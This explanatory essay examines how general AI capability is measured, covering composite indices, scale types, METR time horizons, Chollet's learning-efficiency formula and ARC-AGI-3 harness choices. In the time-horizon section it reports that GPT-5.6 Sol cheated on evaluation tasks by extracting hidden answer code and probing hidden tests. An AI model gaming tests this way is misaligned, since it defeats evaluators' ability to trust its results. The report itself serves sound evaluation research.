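# Measuring the general capability of AI: one dimension, a composite index or a profile

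## Why would anyone want one number for AI capability, and what must it do?

The general capability of an AI system is how well it performs across many kinds of cognitive task, rather than just one, such as chess or translation. Researchers, companies and governments try to measure it to compare AI systems with each other, with earlier systems and with people. They disagree about what to measure, and their tests give results in different units. Nobody has yet found a rule for combining those results that everyone accepts.

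### What people want the number for

The simplest use of a single number is to rank systems, for someone choosing between two models or asking which company is ahead. Individual tests often don't settle which system is better overall, because a model that leads on mathematics may trail on coding.

Tracking progress over the years is harder. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) saturates when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. There may therefore be no single test that works for both this year's models and those of five years ago, since one hard enough for the new models would be too hard for the old ones. To get round this, Epoch AI combined 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

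People also want to compare AI with humans, and the choice of tests matters even more for this comparison. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, places AI models and several tiers of human performance on one scale, but calls this "arguably quite objectionable". Its benchmarks leave out eight tests that humans find easy, and including them could well move the human tiers relative to the AI models.

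The remaining use is setting thresholds. A company may promise extra safeguards, or a legislature may impose duties, once a system passes a stated level of capability. Such a rule requires a measure on which passing that level has a definite meaning that stays the same from year to year.

Governments have faced a similar problem in ranking countries on competitiveness, innovation and sustainability. The standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, describes two camps. Aggregators think a single summary figure can capture something real and is extremely useful for getting the attention of the media and, through them, policy makers. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators, because they regard the weighting used to combine them as arbitrary. People who measure AI divide in much the same way.

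### Five things to compare, in five units

People have proposed comparing AI systems on reasoning, problem solving, learning efficiency, scientific discovery and general capability. Reasoning is usually measured as the percentage of test questions a system answers correctly. One prominent measure of problem solving is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Learning efficiency is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, and one way to express it is the number of actions the system takes relative to a human. Discovery is measured by counting results, such as theorems or compounds. General capability is measured in index points, and the makers of each index decide how big a point is.

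Each of these figures describes a model under particular test conditions. Every test runs the model inside a harness, the software that sets its tools, its memory and the number of attempts it gets, and the same model can score quite differently in another harness. Scores also depend on the model's settings, such as its level of thinking effort. Epoch publishes one value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark, whereas *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores each level of thinking effort separately.

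### The decathlon as an example

The decathlon presents a smaller version of the same problem, and one solution has been in use for over a century. World Athletics' *Decathlon* page calls the event an all-around athletics test. Athletes compete in ten events over two days. Four are timed and six are measured by distance or height, and the athlete with the most total points wins.

A coach who ranks athletes by their 100-metre times is using a single-dimension measure, one that compares them on one kind of performance. The sheet that lists an athlete's ten separate marks is a profile: a set of scores, one for each ability, left uncombined. The points total is a composite index, one number that officials compute from several separate measures by a stated rule. For the running events the rule is

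points = A × (B − T)^C

where T is the athlete's time in seconds and A, B and C are constants that differ from event to event. For the 100 metres they are 25.4347, 18 and 1.81. A time of 10.83 seconds therefore earns about 900 points, and a time of 18 seconds or more earns nothing.

The marks may also reflect a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that researchers infer from the scores they think it explains. In the decathlon, the obvious candidate is "athleticism". In *Decathlon*, the mathematician John Barrow looked at the hundred best totals in the event's history and found that decathletes get most of their points from the long jump, the hurdles and the two sprints. Performance in all four is closely related to flat-out running speed. Decathletes score far fewer points in the throws and the 1,500 metres. If there is one hidden quality, it seems to explain some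 of the events much better than others.

Anyone can compute a composite, but a latent variable is a claim about the world that can be false. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) explains the difference with a thermometer. The height of the mercury is a score, and we trust it as a measurement of temperature because we understand how heat makes mercury expand. We mostly lack that understanding for AI. A model that gets 86% on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, isn't necessarily more capable than one that gets 84%. To tell, we would need to know what the test measures, whether that is a single thing, whether other questions from the same field would reverse the order, and how much of the two-point gap is noise.

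Truong and Koyejo take their standard from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test validly measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in results. By that standard, if "general intelligence" is really a collection of independent abilities, no test of it can be valid. Even people who build one-number scales don't claim to meet this demanding standard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, assumes for simplicity that a single number can capture a model's capabilities, but says that this is "of course not the case".

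A composite can be useful without a latent variable behind it. The decathlon total determines who gets the medal whether or not athleticism is a single trait. But further argument is needed before the total can support claims about how much athleticism an athlete has.

### Why "twice as capable" needs more than a ranking

How much we can conclude from a number depends on its scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of scales in the 1940s, and temperature illustrates most of it.

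Someone who sorts five pans of water from coldest to hottest by touch and numbers them 1 to 5 has made an ordinal scale. It records only their order, so the numbers 1, 2, 10, 50 and 51 would work equally well. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios on an interval scale depend on where its zero is placed, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. The same two temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50, have a ratio of 1.36. Kelvin starts from a true zero, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists it as a ratio scale. On that scale, water at 20 degrees Celsius is about 3.5% hotter than water at 10.

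*Models*, a Stanford University textbook chapter on measurement in AI, gives the general principle that a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if it stays true under every change of numbers that the scale permits.

| Scale | Temperature example | Changes that lose nothing | What one could say of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Pans sorted by touch | Any that keep the order | A is more capable than B |
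| Interval | Celsius | Multiply by a positive number, add a constant | The gap from A to B exceeds the gap from C to D |
| Ratio | Kelvin | Multiply by a positive number | A is twice as capable as B |

People often make ratio claims about AI. Masayoshi Son, for example, promised a machine 10,000 times smarter than a human, as Daniel reported in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial superintelligence* (2024). Length has a ratio scale because two rods can be laid end to end to give a third length that is their sum. The abilities of two models can't be added this way. For this reason, the Stanford University chapter holds that an ability scale can be at most an interval scale, so "10,000 times smarter" has no definite meaning until somebody says what to count.

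For capability scores to form an interval scale, it must also be true, roughly, that every question ranks the models in the same order and that the spacing between models is consistent with the spacing between questions. A model that beats a rival on mathematics questions but loses to it on coding questions violates the first condition. AI researchers are better placed than psychologists to test these conditions, because they can ask a model the same question many times and estimate its chance of success, whereas a person meets each question essentially once.

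The units of a score can mislead readers about ability. An accuracy of 86% is on a ratio scale when it counts correct answers, but as a measure of ability it is at best on an interval scale, and without a fitted statistical model it is only ordinal. Similarly, an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour task, but a system that can complete it is not necessarily twice as capable as one that can manage only the four-hour task.

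Ranking AI systems requires only a number that puts them in order, and so does setting a threshold, provided that the test and the harness stay the same. Claiming that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, because it compares one gap between scores with another.

### The four choices behind any composite

Anyone who builds a composite has to decide what to include, how to normalise the scores, how to weight them and what trade-offs to allow. These decisions can change who wins. At the 1932 Olympics, Jim Bausch won the decathlon with 8,462 points to Akilles Järvinen's 8,292. Under the 1985 scoring tables, the same performances give Järvinen 6,879 and Bausch 6,735, and the athlete who finished fourth moves up to third.

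**What to include.** The OECD handbook warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured" and advises people building an index to start from what they want to measure, not from the data they happen to have. One of its examples is an innovation index that mixes an input, research spending, with an output, the number of new products. An AI capability index built from whatever benchmarks exist will probably give too much weight to tasks that a computer can mark, because those are easy to turn into benchmarks.

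**How to normalise.** Normalisation converts scores in different units to a common scale, here from 0 to 1. Suppose three systems have time horizons of 1, 2 and 16 hours. A common method, min-max, subtracts the lowest score and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest, which gives the middle system (2 − 1) ÷ (16 − 1), or about 0.07. Taking logarithms first, so that each doubling counts the same, gives it 0.25, and using only the ranks gives it 0.5. Each method is defensible, but the middle system's contribution to the index varies more than sevenfold between them.

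The underlying worry is about commensurability, or whether a gain of one unit means the same amount of improvement on each component. The decathlon's officials originally aimed to give about 1,000 points for the world record in each event. Records have since improved at different rates, and Barrow calculates that Usain Bolt's 100-metre record would earn 1,202 points and Jürgen Schult's discus record 1,383, a gap of 181 points between two world records.

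**How to weight.** A weight is the share that a component has in the index. According to the handbook, weights are value judgements, whichever statistical method produces them. This is true even of equal weights. An index with three mathematics tests and one memory test, all weighted equally, is three-quarters mathematics. When components are correlated, the same thing can also be counted twice. In one European index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. One can argue that the index counted one thing twice, or that these were two aspects of the subject that each deserved a full share. Statistics alone can't settle which view is right. The decathlon likewise counts running speed several times.

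Anyone who combines several scores into one number must decide how far a high score on one component may offset a low score on another, which is called compensability. Adding up points allows a good deal of it, other rules allow less, and some reward lopsided performers. In the decathlon, compensability depends partly on the power C in the scoring formula. Roman Šebrle's 9,026 points once ranked ahead of Tomáš Dvořák's 8,994. The sports scientist Wim Westera set C to 2 in every event and refitted the other constants, which favours outstanding single performances over consistent ones, and Dvořák then led by 9,468 to 9,318.

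This choice may matter most for a threshold. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability gets little help from a total in which weakness elsewhere can offset that ability. The handbook accepts composites if their builders are open about their choices, test how much the results change under different ones, and let readers break the total into its parts. For example, it breaks down a United Nations index of technological achievement, on which Finland scored 74 and Japan 70. Finland scored 19 out of 100 on patents, where Japan scored 100, but 86 on the spread of the internet, where Japan scored 21.

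## Can reasoning or problem solving stand for capability as a whole?

One way to avoid choosing weights is to rely on a single-dimension measure that seems to draw on most of what we mean by capability. The two most common measures of this kind are hard reasoning tests and the time horizon.

### Hard reasoning tests and how they wear out

The argument for reasoning tests is that difficult questions require several abilities at once, such as careful reading, knowledge of a field and reasoning through many steps. Three such tests have been prominent.

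Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, written by specialists in over a hundred subjects, with short answers that can be checked. FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, launched with 50 research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require hardly any knowledge. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

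| Test | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (January 2025) | 67.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0%, o3 (May 2025) | 92.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |

In about fourteen months, two of the three tests went from being too hard to compare the leading models well to being too easy. In July 2025, a score of 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 meant two or three problems solved, so luck on a single problem could change the ranking of the leading models. By September 2026, Epoch had declared the tier saturated, and no later model can score more than 2.4 points above GPT-6 Astra. The percentage is useful for comparing models mainly when it falls between these extremes.

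Mistakes in the answer key also matter more near the top of the scale. A model that solves every problem correctly still loses points where the key is wrong, and two excellent models' scores may differ only because one happens to match more of the errors. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that had affected 42% of FrontierMath problems, and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems.

Scores on these tests start low partly because of how people build the tests. Humanity's Last Exam left out questions that the best models of the time could answer. Models start near zero on a set chosen this way, whatever their general capability, so the early rise in scores probably exaggerates how much they improved.

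A harder test would fix saturation for a while, but it wouldn't settle which hard test to use, and the leader depends on that choice. In Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 67.7% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam but trails it by 58.7% to 64.6% on a test of scientific work at a computer. Epoch researcher Lee found a similar split in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, where he scored models on each subject separately. Astra set a record of 170 points on mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 beat it on software engineering by 167 to 164.

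Tests of this sort also leave some abilities unmeasured. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, but exam questions would probably miss such a weakness because they specify the task exactly. Even ARC-AGI-3, a newer test of how efficiently systems learn, leaves this gap. Its makers say that saturating it wouldn't prove general intelligence, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

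### How METR measures a time horizon

The other measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It is based on how long a task can get before a model starts failing. METR explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as new models come out.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. This average suits ratios, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

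Next, a model attempts each task six times inside a harness, and a program marks the results. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and METR fits h and k separately for each model. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

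Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of half-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are then 4 to 1, 2 to 1, 1 to 2 and 1 to 4. The odds halve each time task length doubles, so k is 1. The curve crosses 80% at 15 minutes and 50% at one hour, even though none of the tasks took an hour. Real curves tend to be slightly flatter. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies that the odds of failure grow about 1.8 times per doubling, compared with 2 times in this example.

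The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a person needs for the task, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the time a person needs explains only part of what makes a task hard for a model.

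### The results so far

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models on it. The first five rows below come from that release.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
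| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
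| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Over the whole period since 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Since the start of 2024, the doubling time has been 89 days. These figures predate METR's March 2026 correction of a mistake in its statistical model. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

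### What the unit buys, and the weights inside it

The time horizon has advantages over a percentage. It puts GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on one scale, although the horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 200 times as long, and METR can in principle raise the ceiling by adding longer tasks. Readers also understand hours of work without knowing anything about the test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls the horizon the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, though she works at METR. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies compete over their time-horizon scores, and investors study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

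Choosing the tasks for a single yardstick has the same effect as choosing weights, so its other supposed advantage, that it needs no weights, is only half true. Nobody has to decide how many points of mathematics equal a point of memory, but somebody still has to decide which tasks to include. When METR moved to the larger set, the measured horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time measured from 2023 onward fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that it is now measuring a slightly different trend. It reasonably considers the new set an improvement, but the two sets give noticeably different estimates of how fast AI is improving.

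The unit depends on whose work is timed. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR itself cautions that its testers have little context for each task, like new hires, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. Counting only successful attempts lowers the measured times, since the people who would have needed longest may give up. It's hard to say which effect is larger. These errors have little effect on the ranking of models, because every model faces the same task lengths, but they matter much more when somebody reads "five hours" as five hours of an actual employee's work.

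### Too few long tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both easier and harder tasks than that. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little basis for an upper bound and its interval ran from roughly 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

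Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those 31; the other times are estimates. The time horizons of the most capable models therefore depend on a few tasks whose lengths are mostly estimated. This is a different form of the saturation seen on percentage tests, where good models bunch together just under 100. Here their scores spread over an enormous range of values that the data can't tell apart.

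GPT-5.6 Sol made the problem worse by cheating. METR (2026) tested it in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. That could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the attempts as successes gives over 270 hours but credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and the upper end of the interval is then 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

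METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. To judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable, it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, and it concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. I think this is fairly strong evidence against using the horizon alone, since METR created that measure and still needed others to judge the model.

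### Half the time is a low bar

A tool that fails half the time is of limited use for many jobs, and a model's progress can look different when a higher success rate is required. On METR's older task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* points out that the 80% figure was about the same as for older models.

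In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objects to the reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, partly because he considers the 50% mark arbitrary. He argues that the tasks that seem exhausted at 50% leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, where Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours, well inside the range that the tasks cover.

Measuring a 99% horizon is less practical because, according to METR, it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could then distort the result. METR also finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects the same at higher reliability. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but it doesn't help someone comparing two particular models, because the one with the longer 50% horizon may have the shorter 80% horizon.

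### Mostly software

The more basic objection is that nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Marcus gives the counterexample of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. We can't infer from a 16-hour horizon whether a model can do that. METR agrees that the figure doesn't apply to other kinds of task. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

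The time-horizon method may not work in some fields, because a horizon is meaningful only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model. When METR extended the method to other benchmarks, it excluded those on which the time people need barely predicted whether models succeeded.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can mark, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, partly addresses this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement. In one, models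 designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest how much the tidiness of tasks matters. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend to current models gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of that gap comes from measuring tasks by how long people take, since an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three unexplained.

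AI performance on real work is improving too, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Even within AI research at one company, a single time horizon would depend on how many tasks of each kind were in the set.

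## How would learning efficiency be measured?

Exam scores and time horizons measure what a system can already do, but not how much training it needed. François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, makes the case for looking at the training in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers who know a task in advance can get a system to almost any level of skill at it, by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. High skill is then poor evidence that the system could handle other tasks.

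Suppose two people speak equally good Italian, one after a year of lessons and the other after ten. They would get the same mark in an exam, but we'd expect the faster learner to pick up Portuguese sooner. Chollet calls this efficiency in acquiring skills "intelligence". A system could therefore have high general capability without being very intelligent in his sense.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet imagines a system that trains on a task and then produces a program to perform it. A learning algorithm might practise on ten levels of a video game, for instance, and produce a player that has to cope with levels it has never seen. The system's intelligence is roughly the average, over all the tasks in a chosen scope, of

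value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task, and value is how much we care about reaching it. The other three terms are amounts of information, which Chollet measures by the length of the shortest program that does a given job. Suppose the shortest program that plays our video game well is 1,000 bits long.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
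|---|---|---|
| Priors | The share of that program's information that the system has before training | 200 bits, or 0.2 |
| Experience | The relevant information, new to the system, that it receives in training | 400 bits, or 0.4 |
| Generalisation difficulty | The share still missing if one has the untrained system and the shortest program that plays the practice levels perfectly | 400 bits, or 0.4 |

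Leaving value and skill aside, this system scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. A slower learner, which needs to see the same facts more than once before it learns them, might accumulate 800 bits of experience and score 0.4. A system that starts with the winning program has priors of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0, so it scores zero even though it plays perfectly. The full formula also weights each course of training by its probability and counts only courses that bring the system to the required skill.

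This is still a composite index. Somebody has to choose the tasks and decide how much skill at each one is worth. The value term then puts skill at different tasks on a common scale. Chollet acknowledges that these choices are subjective. He would use tasks that matter to humans, and he rejects proposals such as universal intelligence, which aim for a single absolute scale.

Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a real system, because mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest program for a job. Compressing a program gives an upper limit on the length, but the formula uses differences and ratios of such lengths, so errors could push the result either way. The lengths also depend somewhat on the programming language, which hardly matters for a long program but could matter a lot for the solution to a short puzzle. Chollet hoped for a computable approximation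 but conceded that measuring prior knowledge in full would be impractical. ARC-AGI-1, the puzzle set he released with the paper, doesn't quantify generalisation difficulty.

In practice he recommends holding constant whatever we can't measure. If two systems face the same tasks, have to reach the same level of skill and start with similar priors, the one that needs less experience is more intelligent. For the priors he turns to Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic notions of objects, agents, small numbers and geometry. A fair test for humans and machines would require no other knowledge.

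Even if all this is right, learning efficiency may not cover everything we mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, expresses that doubt while granting that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet offers his definition as a useful one among many. The doubt is stronger for general capability, since a sixty-year-old surgeon may learn new techniques more slowly than a student and still operate better.

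### Turning the idea into a score

ARC-AGI-3 is the foundation's attempt to measure learning efficiency without computing the formula. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes it as a set of 135 small video games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting. Each game's first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", to keep the required knowledge close to Core Knowledge.

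The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the 2025 contest, equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the middle person's count (the third of four or five, for example) as the baseline. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people finished each game, not that a typical person would finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average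 human tester scored 48%.

The score for a level is

(human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 25. Its efficiency is 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8, and its score is 0.8 squared, or 64%. At 40 actions, it would score 25%. The paper's text caps the score at 115%, which limits how much a model can gain from an exploit that completes a level in two moves. (The printed formula also squares the cap, which would allow 132%.) In official tests, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline, so any level it completes earns at least about 4%.

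Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A model that scores 100%, 64% and 25% on the first three levels and then gets stuck has a game score of (1 × 100 + 2 × 64 + 3 × 25) ÷ 15, or about 20%. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 40%. The final result is the unweighted average of the game scores.

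The foundation squares efficiency because it thinks a model needing twice as many actions as a human shouldn't get half marks. That preference is reasonable, but it affects the results; without the squaring, the play in the last example would score 27%. One score can also describe quite different learners. A model that finished every level with about 1.8 times the human number of actions would score 30%, and so might a model that matched people on the early levels and got no further.

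### From half a percent to nearly everything

The best scores rose quickly in 2026. All of those below come from the 55 games that the foundation reserves for testing commercial models.

| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, as rescored in April | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Standard | 62.7% |
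| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% is very low. The 25 public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), or about seven each. In a seven-level game, completing only the tutorial at human pace would earn 3.6%, so the model must have failed most of the tutorials or completed them inefficiently. Four months later, Claude Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, and The Decoder reports that it matched or exceeded human level in four of them. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the testers had time to test the model at only one reasoning effort setting, so its best possible score may be higher.

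The ARC Prize Foundation wrongly predicted that AI systems would need many more actions than people even in the games they solved. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game. Differences between recent models therefore probably depend more on whether they work the games out than on how many moves they waste.

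### Whose efficiency did the test measure?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same games on the same day, and they differ because the two harnesses keep different information from earlier moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the history when it grows too long.

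The choice of harness made more difference than reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 percentage points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the cases that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast and used half as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

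OpenAI had argued for the extra memory in July, based on tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model still had access to its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI concluded that the low score was due more to the settings than to the model, and noted that its own products use the settings that did better.

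According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that standard settings, without provider-specific features, keep comparisons fair. By September it was publishing results both with and without such features. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker built for it.

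OpenAI has the better case for comparisons with humans, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a move ago. A test that takes this memory away from the model handicaps only the model. ARC Prize's interface is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the score then depends partly on how well a model writes notes to itself. The 62.7% is the score of a model with a poor memory, while the 99.9% is the combined score of a model and a memory system.

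A harness can also contain human insight that then counts toward the model's score. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on others. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that, with a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. This is less of a worry with the Provider Adapter, because preserving reasoning is useful in any long conversation and Astra succeeded on nearly every game. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the settings also don't specifically target the benchmark.

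The launch announcement's comparison between models is harder to defend. It lists Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and mentions only in a footnote that the harnesses differed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. OpenAI's July experiment allows another rough check. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with its memory restored, even though it was playing the easier public games. Astra's improvement is therefore large with either harness.

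### Counting dollars, examples or memories

*ARC-AGI-3* calls its decision to combine time, data, computing power and risk into a single count of actions "opinionated". Measuring efficiency by cost gives a different result. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra was thus about twice as efficient as the human baseline in actions, but cost roughly 18 to 25 times as much per game as a human tester.

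ARC Prize also calculates the cost of the electricity that a tester's brain would use, which comes to 0.067 cents per game. This makes the human hundreds of thousands of times cheaper, but it compares electricity alone with a company's list price, which also has to cover chips and staff. Cost per task is useful to a buyer but awkward as a measure of learning, because it changes whenever a company changes its prices. A run with less reasoning can also cost more. In the Standard harness, Astra's run with no reasoning cost $49,791, nearly twice as much as the run at maximum effort, and scored 27 points less. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost and score on separate axes, so readers can weigh one against the other.

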